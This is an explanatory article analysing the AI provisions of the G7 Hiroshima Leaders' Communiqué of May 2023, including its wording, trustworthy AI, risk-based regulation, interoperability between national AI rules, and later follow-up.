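# The AI provisions of the G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué of May 2023

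## The summit, the communiqué and where AI appears in it

The leaders of the Group of Seven issued the G7 Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué, a joint statement, on 20 May 2023 during their annual summit in Hiroshima, Japan. Its 66 paragraphs cover subjects ranging from the war in Ukraine to plastic pollution. Artificial intelligence (AI) appears in one line of the preamble and in a short, cautiously worded passage in paragraph 38, where the leaders instructed their ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process", a round of talks on generative AI (AI that produces text, images, sound or code). By December 2023 those talks had led to guiding principles and a code of conduct for AI developers, according to *G7 Hiroshima Summit 2023* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2024).

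### The G7 and the status of its communiqués

The leaders of the G7 countries (Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States) meet once a year, and the European Union (EU) also takes part. Six of these countries first met in 1975 at Rambouillet, France, to discuss the oil crisis and inflation, and Canada joined a year later. The group never became an international organisation and has "no legal existence, permanent secretariat or official members", according to the French Foreign Ministry in *France's action in the G7* (2026). The presidency rotates each year, and the country that holds it hosts the summit, organises the ministers' meetings and provides the resources. Japan held the presidency in 2023.

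G7 leaders traditionally close a summit with a communiqué, a statement of their agreed positions. They usually decide by consensus, according to G7G20 Documents' *About G7*, so any government can hold out for softer wording. Most of that bargaining happens well before the leaders arrive. Chief negotiators, known as sherpas, work on the issues for about a year, as the Institute of Geoeconomics explains in *Why the G7 has significance as a collective economic defense mechanism*. Eight other countries, including India, South Korea and Australia, sent representatives to Hiroshima, but only the G7 leaders and the EU adopted the communiqué.

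The communiqué does not legally bind the G7 members. According to the US State Department's *International Documents of a Non-Legally Binding Character*, whether a document is binding depends on the parties' intent, as reflected in its language, rather than on its name. US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, apply the same test. They count an undertaking as an international agreement only if the parties intend it to be legally binding, which excludes undertakings meant to have only political effect.

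The Hiroshima communiqué is plainly a political commitment rather than a legally binding one, so a government that ignores it may embarrass itself but will not be held to account by a court. The leaders recognise, stress, encourage and welcome, and they make no provision for ratification, entry into force or the settlement of disputes. The US government published the text among President Biden's papers as the G7's *Joint Statement—Group of Seven (G–7) Nations Hiroshima Leaders' Communiqué* (2023). Bradley (2023) lists "joint statements and communiques" as one of the two modern forms of nonbinding agreement.

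Governments choose this form largely because it is easy to use. In *Non-Legally Binding Exchanges and Instruments*, the United States government told the UN's International Law Commission that a principal benefit is flexibility, since states can make political commitments with a minimum of procedure. The G7 leaders agreed on their AI text less than six months after the release of ChatGPT, far sooner than seven countries and the EU could have negotiated and ratified a treaty. The drawback is that governments may not keep these commitments, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Does the G7 Do?* records critics' complaint that the G7 often lacks follow-through. The summits of 2025 and 2026 both ended without a communiqué, and the leaders issued separate statements on single subjects instead.

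### The run-up, 2016 to May 2023

The G7 had discussed AI before the Hiroshima summit. In 2016, during Japan's previous presidency, the Japanese communications minister proposed common principles for AI development to G7 colleagues in Takamatsu. In 2018 the leaders endorsed a "common vision" for AI at their summit in Charlevoix, Canada.

Other international bodies were then doing much of the detailed work. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under these, AI should benefit people, respect human rights and fairness, be transparent, work safely and have someone accountable for it. The principles are not legally binding either, but they gave the G7 countries a shared vocabulary. The Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) followed in June 2020,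 after Canada and France had promoted it as a place for governments and outside experts to run practical projects. The leaders called on both bodies in paragraph 38. A year after the summit, in *安全、安心で信頼できるＡＩに向けて*, Kishida (2024) called the OECD's cooperation in the Hiroshima AI Process indispensable.

The US company OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and by the following spring the G7 members were responding to it differently. Italy had imposed a temporary ban, and the EU was moving towards tighter rules. In Japan, the summit's host, at least six cabinet ministers had publicly promoted the use of ChatGPT, Sim (2023) reported in *AI programs like ChatGPT to be on G-7 agenda in Hiroshima*. But on 19 April Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told executives of regional newspapers that the leaders would discuss ChatGPT in Hiroshima and that "International rules need to be created", according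 to BusinessWorld's *Japan's Kishida says ChatGPT will be on G7 summit agenda* (2023).

Ten days later the G7 digital and technology ministers met in Takasaki, north-west of Tokyo. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *G7デジタル・技術大臣会合/G7広島サミット* (2023) lists India, Indonesia and Ukraine as guests, along with the OECD and several other international organisations. AI was one of six themes, with data flows, digital infrastructure, internet governance, emerging technologies and competition. On 30 April the ministers adopted a declaration with five annexes. Annex 5, the Action Plan, concerns making tools for trustworthy AI work across borders. The ministry's *Results of G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting in Takasaki, Gunma* (2023) records that the ministers also agreed to convene G7 discussions on generative AI. The ministers had therefore already planned these talks when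 the leaders ordered them in May and added a name, a date and their own authority.

The name "Hiroshima AI Process" came from Kishida. On 9 May, he held an informal meeting with AI experts, one of whom spoke to him in Kishida's voice using a program that had needed two hours of training. Japan's new AI Strategy Council met for the first time two days later. On 15 May, four days before the summit opened, Kishida said he wanted to drive the process, Sim reported. The Asia Business Daily's *G7 "Need for AI Regulation... Discussing Hiroshima Process, Reporting Results This Year* (2023) adds that he expected the leaders to launch it by consensus, with the aim of establishing international norms.

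The leaders discussed AI at their first session, a working lunch on 19 May that also covered the world economy and trade. According to the Japanese government's summary in the Cabinet Office of Japan's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023), the lunch began at about 1.45 p.m. and lasted about 80 minutes. The summary records that the leaders confirmed the need for governance of generative AI and immersive technologies in line with G7 values. They also decided that the responsible ministers would promptly discuss generative AI, as the "Hiroshima AI Process", and report the results within the year. Kishida spoke of "human-centred, trustworthy AI" and used the phrase to argue for the free flow of data across borders, a Japanese priority.

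Some press reports made the leaders' agreement on AI sound firmer than it was. The Asia Business Daily wrote that they had agreed on the need for "control" of AI and put "regulation" in its headline. The Japanese summary uses *gabanansu*, the loanword for "governance", which covers voluntary codes and technical standards as well as law. Swift's Reuters report, *G7 leaders confirm need for governance of generative AI technology*, translated the word correctly. The lunch summary requires the ministers to report their results, but the next day's communiqué contains no such requirement for AI.

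### Where AI appears in the communiqué

Paragraph 1, in the preamble, contains two lists. One begins "We are taking concrete steps to" and has six items, covering support for Ukraine, disarmament, economic security, clean energy, food, and infrastructure finance. The other is more loosely worded and lists ten things the leaders are "determined to work together and with others" to do. The tenth commits them only to "advance international discussions" on AI governance and interoperability, with trustworthy AI as the goal. Interoperability here means that different countries' rules can work together without being identical.

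The rest of the text on AI is in paragraph 38, the first of two under the heading "Digital". When Japan's Cabinet Office extracted the digital parts of the communiqué and underlined what concerned AI, it took the preamble item and paragraphs 38 and 39, but paragraph 39 is about data flows and networks and doesn't mention AI. The leaders also discuss disarmament in paragraph 5, retraining for the digital economy in paragraph 36 and disinformation in paragraph 47 without mentioning AI, though a reader today might look for it there. They treated AI as a question of digital governance and gave it no document of its own, although they issued five stand-alone statements on other subjects, which *G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists beside the communiqué.

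Paragraph 38 also covers subjects other than AI. It has eighteen sentences, and a run of seven in the middle is mainly about AI.

- **Governance behind technology.** The leaders begin with the observation that international governance of new digital technologies has "not necessarily kept pace". They want to identify gaps and fragmentation.
- **Shared values.** AI enters here, in one breath with metaverses (shared virtual worlds) and quantum technology. Governance in all these areas should follow "shared democratic values", and a list of them runs from fairness to the protection of personal data. Sentences on technology companies, the safety of children online and internet governance follow.
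- **Standards.** The run on AI starts with technical standards, which the leaders want companies, researchers and civil society to help develop alongside governments.
- **Interoperability.** The leaders stress the importance of AI rules that work together, and concede in the same sentence that approaches "may vary across G7 members". They back the development of tools for trustworthy AI.
- **Generative AI.** They see a need to take stock of its opportunities and challenges "immediately", and they turn to the OECD for analysis and to GPAI for practical projects.
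- **The instruction.** Ministers are to establish the Hiroshima AI Process through a G7 working group. Possible topics include copyright, transparency and disinformation.
- **The Action Plan.** The leaders welcome the ministers' plan from Takasaki.

After that they return to metaverses and end with computing research and digital trade.

### Reading the verbs by strength

Because nothing in a communiqué is enforceable, the choice of verb is the best guide to how firmly the leaders meant to commit themselves. The G7 has no official scale for these verbs, so the ranking below relies on their ordinary meaning and on who has to act as a result.

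| Verb | Uses in paragraph 38 | Example | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognize | 5 | the need to take stock of generative AI | nobody |
| encourage | 2 | analysis by the OECD, projects by GPAI | outside bodies, if they wish |
| support | 1 | tools for trustworthy AI | international organisations, with G7 backing |
| commit | 1 | open, multi-stakeholder work on AI standards | the G7 governments, at no set time |
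| task | 3 | establishing the Hiroshima AI Process | the relevant ministers, with a date |

"Recognize" is the most frequent of the five verbs and the weakest, because a leader who recognises a need has only agreed that it exists. The word "immediately" makes the sentence on generative AI sound urgent, but it depends on "recognize", so on its own it obliges nobody to start. "Encourage" is at least addressed to someone, but the leaders only encourage the OECD to "consider" analysis, which leaves two steps between the communiqué and any actual work. With "support", the leaders themselves back an activity, though they name no sum of money and no particular tool.

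"Commit" is the only verb in the AI passage with which the leaders expressly make a promise in their own name, and the promise is thin. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000), a study of how far Canada and the United States kept their summit promises, used a definition under which a commitment must be "discrete, specific" and must move members towards an identified target. "Further advancing" a way of developing standards has a direction but no point of completion. The instruction to set up the Hiroshima AI Process does not use the word "commit", but it meets the definition much better because ministers can clearly be seen to have set up the process or not.

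The wording's effect on what governments later do is less certain. Rapson and Kirton (2024), who study compliance with G7 and G20 commitments, suggest that more binding language could create a shared sense of urgency, but caution that outside factors largely determine performance. A strong verb therefore shows what the leaders intended but is weak evidence of what their governments would do.

"Task" differs from the other four because it assigns work to identifiable office-holders who answer to the leaders. It occurs three times in the paragraph. Ministers have to "consider collective approaches" on metaverses and "consider ways" to promote digital trade, so both tasks require only consideration, and neither has a deadline. On AI, they have to "establish" something in cooperation with the OECD and GPAI "by the end of this year", which is the only date attached to any of the three tasks.

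## Trustworthy AI, democratic values and risk

In paragraph 38, the G7 leaders say that the governance of AI should respect their "shared democratic values" and give nine examples: fairness, accountability, transparency, safety, privacy, human rights, fundamental freedoms, the protection of personal data, and protection from online harassment, hate and abuse. No G7 government would object to any of these, so the list shows what the governments could agree on. But the leaders do not explain the values, which leaves anyone who builds or regulates AI with little guidance.

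### The list of values

The communiqué's list of values covers "the governance of the digital economy", not only AI, and it concerns the rules for technologies rather than the technologies themselves. A bank could not test its credit-scoring system against the list. "Fairness", for example, might mean that the system makes equally few mistakes for men and women, or that it ignores the applicant's sex. These aims can conflict, and the leaders do not choose between them.

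The leaders use the word "democratic" to distinguish their approach to AI from that of authoritarian governments. An authoritarian government may also want AI to be safe, and it may protect personal data from companies while collecting as much as it likes itself. Human rights and fundamental freedoms are harder for it to accept because they limit what the state may do. The leaders make this distinction indirectly in paragraph 38 and explicitly in paragraph 39, where they say they want to "counter the influence of authoritarian approaches" in the digital world.

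The G7 had no fixed list of democratic values. The *Ministerial Declaration* (2023), which the G7's digital ministers adopted in Takasaki three weeks before the communiqué, recalled a promise from the Summit for Democracy that "democratic principles" should shape new technologies, including AI. The ministers' examples were equality, inclusion, sustainability, transparency, accountability, diversity and respect for human rights, including privacy. The leaders' list adds fairness, safety and protection from online abuse but omits equality and sustainability. Neither group claimed its list was complete.

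### Trustworthy AI and the OECD AI Principles

The leaders call trustworthy AI their "common vision and goal". They use the term four times, once in the preamble and three times in paragraph 38, but never define it. The preamble comes closest to a definition when it refers to trustworthy AI "in line with our shared democratic values". This wording is ambiguous, since the values could be what makes AI trustworthy or a further condition.

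The ministers were more specific, writing that the OECD AI Principles "provide guidance for trustworthy AI" and promising to promote trustworthy AI on the basis of those principles. They did not define the term, but they referred readers to a text that gives it some content. The leaders mention the OECD four times in paragraph 38, as a forum, a source of analysis and a partner for their ministers, but do not mention its AI Principles.

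The omission changes little in substance. In *The Path to Trustworthy AI*, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, CSIS fellow Hiroki Habuka compared the texts and found that fairness, accountability, transparency and safety mirror the OECD's principles. Respect for human rights is also common to the texts.

The match is not complete, however. Protection from online harassment, hate and abuse has no counterpart among the OECD principles and belongs more to the debate about social media. The leaders use nearly the same phrase in paragraph 47, where they discuss media freedom. Their list consists mostly of protections and omits the OECD's aim that AI should benefit people, though they acknowledge the "opportunities" of generative AI elsewhere in the paragraph that contains the list.

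Habuka sees the main novelty in a second, less noticed list, which appears in the sentence on technical standards. There the leaders recognise the importance of procedures that advance transparency, openness, fair processes, impartiality, privacy and inclusiveness. The OECD also recommends some procedures, such as systematic risk management, but according to Habuka it does not explicitly address openness or fair process in general. He concedes that both terms are open to interpretation. The leaders say these procedures are meant to promote "responsible AI", a term they also leave undefined.

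The communiqué does not define "trustworthy", which allowed governments with quite different laws to share the goal of trustworthy AI. For the same reason, nobody can use the communiqué to show that a G7 country has missed that goal.

### "Human-centric" and "risk-based"

Two terms that readers might expect are missing from the leaders' text on AI. Both appear in the Takasaki declaration, and one also appears in the Action Plan of the G7 (2023).

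| Term | Leaders' communiqué | Takasaki declaration | Action Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trustworthy AI" | yes | yes | yes |
| "human-centric", of AI | no | yes | yes |
| "risk-based", of AI rules | no | yes | no |
| OECD AI Principles | no | yes | yes |

"Human-centric" AI roughly means AI that serves people and respects their rights. The ministers apply the term to both AI and the policies that govern it, and they link it to human rights, privacy and data protection. The leaders use similar terms only in other contexts, when they say they want a "human-centered, inclusive and resilient" world (paragraph 3) and take a "human centered approach" to nutrition (paragraph 32).

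The ministers wrote that AI policies and regulations should be "risk-based and forward-looking" to keep an "open and enabling environment" for AI while reducing its dangers. They wanted to control dangerous AI without imposing heavy rules on harmless AI. The Action Plan covers tools for assessing and managing risk, but the term "risk-based" does not appear in it.

The leaders "welcome" the Action Plan, which signals approval without adopting all its wording, so they did not indirectly adopt the missing terms. The ministers themselves had used the stronger word "endorse", as did the leaders in paragraph 39 for an annex on data flows from the same Takasaki meeting and in paragraph 36 for a plan by the labour ministers. In paragraph 29, the leaders welcome a plan on critical minerals but also instruct ministers to implement it, and they add no such instruction for AI. At most, then, they mildly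 approved a plan that contains "human-centric". They gave even less support to "risk-based", because it appears only in the main declaration, which they do not welcome as a whole.

The missing wording does not show that the leaders rejected either idea. They represented the same governments as the ministers and had far less space for AI, and Kishida himself had spoken of "human-centred" AI at the leaders' lunch the day before. "Risk-based" may be absent simply because the ministers used it to describe "policies and regulations", and the leaders do not mention regulation of AI at all. They write instead of "governance", "policy instruments" and "legally binding frameworks".

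On the other hand, the leaders' negotiators copied several of the ministers' sentences almost word for word, so they must have seen the missing phrases. Neither text explains why the negotiators left them out. Reuters' *G7 should adopt 'risk-based' AI regulation, ministers say* (2023) reports that Japan's industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, had hoped for "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation", while the EU was hurrying to pass its AI Act. That difference makes a dispute over the word "regulation" plausible, but the report came three weeks before the summit and is not evidence of how the leaders' text was drafted.

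Habuka does not explain the drafting either. He treats the two documents together as "the G7 statements" and writes that the G7 members agreed on risk-based rules. This is a fair description of G7 policy, since the ministers spoke for their governments. But a reader can easily think that the leaders had signed a text containing the phrase "risk-based".

### One hiring tool, two kinds of risk-based rules

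Risk-based regulation places stricter demands on an AI system the more harm that the system, or a particular use of it, could cause. It can be harder to agree on how risky a given system is than on this principle, for example when software reads job applications, scores the applicants and shows a recruiter the top five.

In the EU, legislators have made that decision in advance. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, has four levels of risk, which the European Commission describes in *AI Act*. The law bans uses with unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk ones. Systems with limited or minimal risk face light duties or none. Software that sorts CVs for recruitment is high-risk, whichever employer uses it.

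The exceptions are limited. Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, a provider can argue that its system poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but systems that profile people never qualify. The provider must document this assessment before it sells the system, register the system, and show the authorities its reasoning if they ask.

The European Commission gives worked examples of which recruitment tools are high-risk. A tool that ranks candidates is high-risk even if recruiters may override it, because its scores are a main input to their decision and it could rank women or people with disabilities lower. Software that only schedules interviews falls under an exception. A program that helps applicants tailor their own CVs is outside the high-risk category altogether, since the applicant controls it and the employer never sees its advice.

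The American approach has no such list. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary guide for organisations, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). As Habuka explains, it relies on someone assessing each system by how serious the harm could be and how likely it is. An employer with the same hiring software would consider how often it might wrongly reject people and how badly that would hurt them, then decide what to do. A shop that hires ten people a year and a chain that hires ten thousand could reach different decisions. Both would still be subject to discrimination law.

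Habuka therefore warns policymakers to be careful with the term "risk-based". He argues that its meaning varies from country to country, and that these meanings may share little more than the general principle that regulation should be necessary and proportionate. On this view, the ministers in Takasaki agreed on the term without resolving their disagreement about what it means.

Habuka is right about the disagreement, but it is less about how risk is defined than his comparison suggests. The EU legislators also define risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the annotated text in Springlex's *Article 6 Classification rules for high-risk AI systems*. The main difference is who assesses the risk and what the law requires afterwards. This supports Habuka's warning, because two governments can share a definition of risk and still treat the same hiring tool very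 differently.

The term does, however, rule out treating all AI alike, which Nishimura had wanted to avoid. It also described the EU's own draft law, so both sides could agree to it without giving anything up.

NIST is revising its framework, and the EU has since amended the AI Act, whose final text it published in July 2024. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) summarises the amending regulation of 8 July 2026. The amendments keep the risk-based approach and mainly adjust deadlines, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*. The high-risk rules for uses such as recruitment will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). One reason for the delay is that Europe's standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for the technical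 standards that companies need. By October 2026 they had published only one. The EU classes the hiring tool as high-risk, but its provider does not yet have to meet the high-risk requirements.

Generative AI also forced the EU to go beyond its original scheme. The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems by risk, but general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have no single use by which to classify them. The same model can write both poems and job rejections. The Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, and the European Parliament therefore added a chapter on these models, and the Act regulates them by their capabilities.

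In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's website still described the revision as in progress in August 2026. Employers can still check whether their hiring software disadvantages women, but the order shows how far G7 governments can diverge on subjects closely related to fairness, the first item on the leaders' list, and to disinformation, which also concerned them.

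### The dangers named and left out

The dangers that the G7 leaders name in paragraph 38 are mostly those of the internet. They mention online harassment, hate and abuse, the sexual exploitation of children, threats to children's privacy, and foreign information manipulation, including disinformation. The communiqué only loosely supports Habuka's description of the abuse and the threats to children as risks of AI, since its sentence on children is about technology companies and their platforms. Disinformation is the only one of these dangers that the leaders link specifically to generative AI, as a possible topic for the ministers.

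The leaders also left out the ministers' clearest statement on the political misuse of AI. In the Takasaki declaration, the G7 ministers opposed any use of AI to weaken democratic values, silence free speech or endanger human rights. The nearest equivalent in the communiqué is paragraph 39, where the leaders oppose using digital technologies in general to infringe human rights.

The leaders leave out several dangers that now dominate discussions of AI safety. They do not mention loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions and they cannot stop it, or dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a power grid. Their list of values includes "safety", which could in principle cover both, but in the next sentence they write about safety in connection with platforms and children.

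The leaders also do not address military use of AI, although it would have fit in several places. In paragraph 28 they want to prevent others from using the G7's most advanced technologies for threatening military purposes, in paragraph 30 they support export controls on microelectronics and cyber surveillance systems, and in paragraph 48 they discuss terrorists who exploit new technologies. They do not mention AI in any of these passages, and they do not discuss how their own armed forces might use it.

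Habuka concludes that the G7 texts show more concern about AI that produces and spreads harmful content than about problems inherent in the technology, such as a lack of predictability or explainability. There was a good case for this priority in May 2023. Reuters reported that ChatGPT had become the fastest-growing app in history and that Italy had taken it offline over a possible breach of personal data rules, lifting the ban only the day before the ministers met. Governments could see these problems and already had laws and officials to deal with them, and the G7 had its own Rapid Response Mechanism for disinformation. The case for worrying about loss of control still rested largely on argument.

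The concern about abuse has also proved justified. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent.

Still, the leaders could have acknowledged the other dangers without committing themselves to anything, as they did with the many other things they "recognize" in the communiqué. The worry was public before they met, since Reuters had mentioned a call for world leaders to hold a summit on controlling the technology.

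Harmful content and unpredictability are also harder to separate than Habuka's contrast suggests. A developer who cannot predict what a model will produce cannot reliably stop it from producing disinformation or abuse. The hiring tool has a similar problem. The European Commission points out that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, which makes it hard to tell whether a job applicant was treated unfairly. The leaders asked for fairness and accountability but did not mention this technical problem, which makes both harder to achieve.

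## Making different national AI rules work together

The G7 governments all wanted trustworthy AI but did not plan to pass the same laws. In paragraph 38, the G7 leaders therefore stress the importance of "interoperability between AI governance frameworks", a phrase that also appears in the Takasaki declaration. According to slides on the website of the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations forum on internet policy, the G7 working group's talks on AI focused on interoperability.

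### Interoperability, harmonisation and mutual recognition

Suppose the developer of the hiring software wants to sell it in the EU, Japan and the United States. The developer writes a single risk assessment covering whom the software could harm, how likely and serious the harm would be, and how the developer tested for bias. Whether this assessment is enough depends on how compatible the three sets of rules are.

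Under harmonisation, all three governments would adopt the same rules, and a document that satisfied one authority should satisfy the others.

Under mutual recognition, each government would accept approvals from the other two. The EU and Japan have had such an agreement for some electrical products since 2002, which lets a Japanese body certify that a product meets EU requirements. A similar agreement for hiring software would be hard to set up because neither Japan nor the US federal government runs an approval scheme for it.

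Interoperability requires less of governments. Each keeps its own rules and makes its own decisions, but the rules share enough terms, methods and documents that the developer can reuse most of its work. The developer might add a chapter for the EU rather than start again.

The leaders define none of these terms. They recognise that "approaches and policy instruments" may vary across G7 members, and Habuka concludes in his 2023 commentary for CSIS that they were not trying to harmonise these. Mutual recognition remains possible, but nothing in the text on AI suggests it. The best clue to what they meant is in paragraph 39, on data flows. There, the leaders say they want to identify "commonalities, complementarities and elements of convergence" between existing rules to foster future interoperability. If they had the same method in mind for AI, governments would first compare their rules,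 then build on the overlap.

The leaders support only "international discussions" on interoperability, so they could keep this commitment without making any two countries' rules compatible.

### The case for interoperability

The leaders do not set out their reasoning. They seem to think that governments should aim for interoperability because G7 members share a goal but will keep different laws, and common tools and technical standards can bridge the resulting gaps and fragmentation.

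The G7 leaders share the goal of trustworthy AI, which gives their governments a reason to cooperate. But they do not define the term, so the goal gives developers no common criteria to meet.

G7 members were likely to keep different AI laws. According to Habuka, the EU and Canada favoured comprehensive and binding rules, while Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States preferred guidance for particular sectors. The ministers treated some variation as desirable, writing in Takasaki that AI rules should suit their context, including its geographic, sectoral and ethical aspects. A later ministerial statement, issued on 7 September (G7, 2023), allowed each jurisdiction to apply the planned guiding principles for AI through law, voluntary commitments or both.

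The link between different laws and "gaps and fragmentation" is weaker. The leaders call these problems "potential" and do not explicitly blame them on differences between national laws. They also group together two separate problems: gaps, where nobody has a suitable rule, and fragmentation, where several governments have rules that do not fit together. Interoperability helps only with fragmentation. If none of the three governments required the developer to test for bias against disabled applicants, their rules could be compatible and still leave those applicants unprotected.

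There is better evidence that common tools can help. The ministers' examples include regulatory and non-regulatory frameworks, technical standards and methods of checking AI systems. The OECD's *Common guideposts to promote interoperability in AI risk management* compares several frameworks for managing AI risk and finds that they all follow a similar, sometimes functionally equivalent, process. The OECD expects interoperability to reduce the costs of compliance and enforcement. On this evidence, the developer can probably reuse much of its analysis in all three markets. But an authority doesn't have to accept the result just because the steps are similar, and countries may still differ in how much risk they will tolerate.

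Interoperability was also politically easier than harmonisation, which would have required at least some members to change their laws or plans. The G7 decides by consensus, so the leaders may have chosen interoperability because it was the most they could agree on, rather than because they thought it would work best.

### Three changes to the ministers' wording

The leaders' sentences on interoperability and standards closely follow the Takasaki declaration, which makes the differences easy to see. Three of them could matter.

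The G7 ministers wanted standards bodies to work through "private sector-led multistakeholder processes", in which companies take the lead but researchers, civil society and others also take part. The leaders kept "multi-stakeholder processes" but dropped "private sector-led". The leaders' wording gives companies a less privileged position, but it does not say who should lead instead, and companies still supply much of the expertise in practice.

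The leaders also shortened the ministers' "like-minded approaches" to "approaches". This was probably just an edit rather than an admission that the members' approaches had less in common than the ministers claimed, since "like-minded" returned in the same sentence in the ministers' statement of 1 December (G7, 2023). The phrase was also awkward, because the ministers had written that like-minded approaches may vary.

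The leaders commit to involving many groups in developing AI standards, but in a way that is "respectful of legally binding frameworks". Adding this condition is the most significant change from the ministers' passage on AI. The wording suggests that standards should not override or weaken the law, whoever writes them.

The EU, which was then negotiating its AI Act, was the obvious beneficiary. Komiya and Mukherjee (2023) reported in *G7 calls for adoption of international technical standards for AI*, published on the day of the communiqué, that the EU had moved closer to passing the law that month. They also quoted European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen, who wanted AI systems to be "accurate, reliable, safe and non-discriminatory, regardless of their origin". A foreign developer could therefore expect to face EU rules even if it complied with the rules at home.

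Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. The EU therefore had good reason to care who writes standards and whether those standards comply with the law. After the G7 leaders agreed on a voluntary code for AI developers in October, the European Commission's *Commission welcomes G7 leaders' agreement on Guiding Principles* (2023) described the G7 texts as a complement to the EU's binding rules.

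No published source confirms that the EU asked for the new phrase or objected to "private sector-led", though, so both are inferences. Canada was also considering a binding AI law, and "legally binding frameworks" could equally cover existing laws on privacy or discrimination.

### The Action Plan

The leaders left the practical work on interoperability largely to the Action Plan. Its title refers to interoperability "between tools for trustworthy AI", which is narrower than interoperability between governance frameworks. For example, a common template for risk assessments would let a developer fill in one form, but an authority could still reject it. The Action Plan discusses both kinds, and a summary by Japan's Cabinet Office changes the plan's title to refer to "AI governance frameworks".

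In the plan, the G7 ministers undertake to do four main things:

- **Widen participation in standards bodies.** They will raise awareness of international work on AI standards, help people learn how to take part and encourage organisations to adopt the results. The Takasaki declaration gives special emphasis to small companies, start-ups and academia.
- **Hold a workshop or roundtable.** Experts and innovators from G7 members would discuss how governance frameworks can work together, and tools such as risk assessment, auditing and possible certification schemes. They would also consider how to support small companies that operate across borders.
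- **Develop common metrics and tools.** The ministers welcome collaboration on these with the OECD, GPAI and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture.
- **Reach out to developing and emerging economies.** They want more of these countries to adopt and implement the OECD AI Principles.

The plan contains no deadlines or budget, and its wording is cautious. The ministers only "endeavor to promote dialogue" through the workshop and "seek to enhance" their work with developing countries. They do not promise that any government will accept a certificate or risk assessment from abroad.

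There appears to be no public record, in English or Japanese, that the promised workshop took place. The ministers did not mention it in their September 2023 statement, although they again promised to promote interoperable tools. They may have held it without publicity, or the Hiroshima AI Process, which began soon after they promised the workshop, may have replaced it.

A similar event did take place in Tokyo in 2025. *Tokyo Innovation Workshop*, from the Japanese research institute NICT, lists the interoperability of international AI governance frameworks among the event's themes. But the workshop was part of a project associated with GPAI, not part of the G7 Action Plan, and experts and officials came from around the world. According to *Advancing human-centric AI*, an article on the OECD's AI website, participants wanted to take further the idea of "comparative frameworks for AI regulatory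 interoperability", among others, so experts were still proposing the kind of comparison that interoperability depends on two years after Takasaki.

In October 2024, the G7 ministers were still promising to "step up our efforts to enhance interoperability among our AI governance approaches". The G7 also continued its outreach to developing countries, but with a different emphasis. In a 2025 statement on the website of the Prime Minister of Canada, the G7 leaders promised to help bridge gaps in AI infrastructure and capacity, and to invest in locally led AI projects. This could help poorer countries use AI, but it would not necessarily make their rules compatible with those of the G7.

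### Standards, law and liability

Habuka supported the G7's work on standards but warned that standards are "not a panacea". A technical standard can specify how to measure a system's performance. One of his examples is a standard for assessing how well machine-learning systems classify things. A common method lets authorities in countries with different laws compare results. But fairness and accountability also depend on social judgments, which in his view require continuing discussion with the people affected.

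His more serious objection is that the G7 texts do not explicitly address how standards relate to regulation. If an international standard does not match a country's regulations and its rules on civil liability, which determine who pays for harm, companies will still face inconsistent demands. The leaders' phrase "respectful of legally binding frameworks" suggests that the law comes first, but it leaves unclear whether a company that follows a standard will satisfy the law.

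In the United States, the developer of the hiring software could base its assessment on NIST's voluntary framework, and in Japan on the government's voluntary AI guidelines for business. Following either might reassure customers, but it would not prevent a rejected applicant from suing for discrimination. In the EU, once the high-risk rules apply, the developer will have to meet legal requirements on risk management, data and human oversight. An international standard might help it meet them, but only standards that the EU has officially recognised give a presumption of compliance.

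Liability rules are harder to align. In February 2025, the European Commission announced it would withdraw its proposed directive on AI liability, which would have harmonised some rules for people who sue over harm from AI. Many such claims therefore still depend on each EU country's own law. A risk assessment may help a developer's defence much more in one court than in another.

### The 2025 study

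Habuka was more optimistic in a later paper with Socol de la Osa, *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* (2025). They found "a high degree of interoperability" between G7 members' AI frameworks and the Hiroshima AI Process's code of conduct for developers. For each of the code's 11 items, which include risk assessment, security and public reporting, they looked for corresponding sections in laws and guidance from Canada, the EU, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

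This method shows that governments share many concerns, but not that an authority in one country would accept a document written for another. Two texts can both call for risk assessment even if one makes it a legal duty and the other only a suggestion, and much of the material compared is voluntary. Canada's entry, for instance, relies on a voluntary code for generative AI, not on its proposed law.

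Some of the overlap is also unsurprising, because G7 governments wrote the Hiroshima code with their existing policies in mind, and Japan then built the Hiroshima principles into its business guidelines. The code covers only "advanced" AI systems, a term without a precise definition, so it may not apply to the hiring software.

Habuka and Socol de la Osa recognise several of these limits, writing that companies still face a "complex regulatory patchwork" and that the code is not specific enough to be of much practical use. CSIS's *Shaping Global AI Governance*, an earlier version of their work, makes the same criticisms. Their remedies include a common vocabulary, standard formats for company reports, and ways for people to obtain redress. They also suggest that governments refer to the code in their laws or copy its content into them, which would begin to address Habuka's 2023 objection.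 The high interoperability they found is therefore best seen as a basis for compatible rules, not as evidence that the rules already work together.

### How the laws have changed

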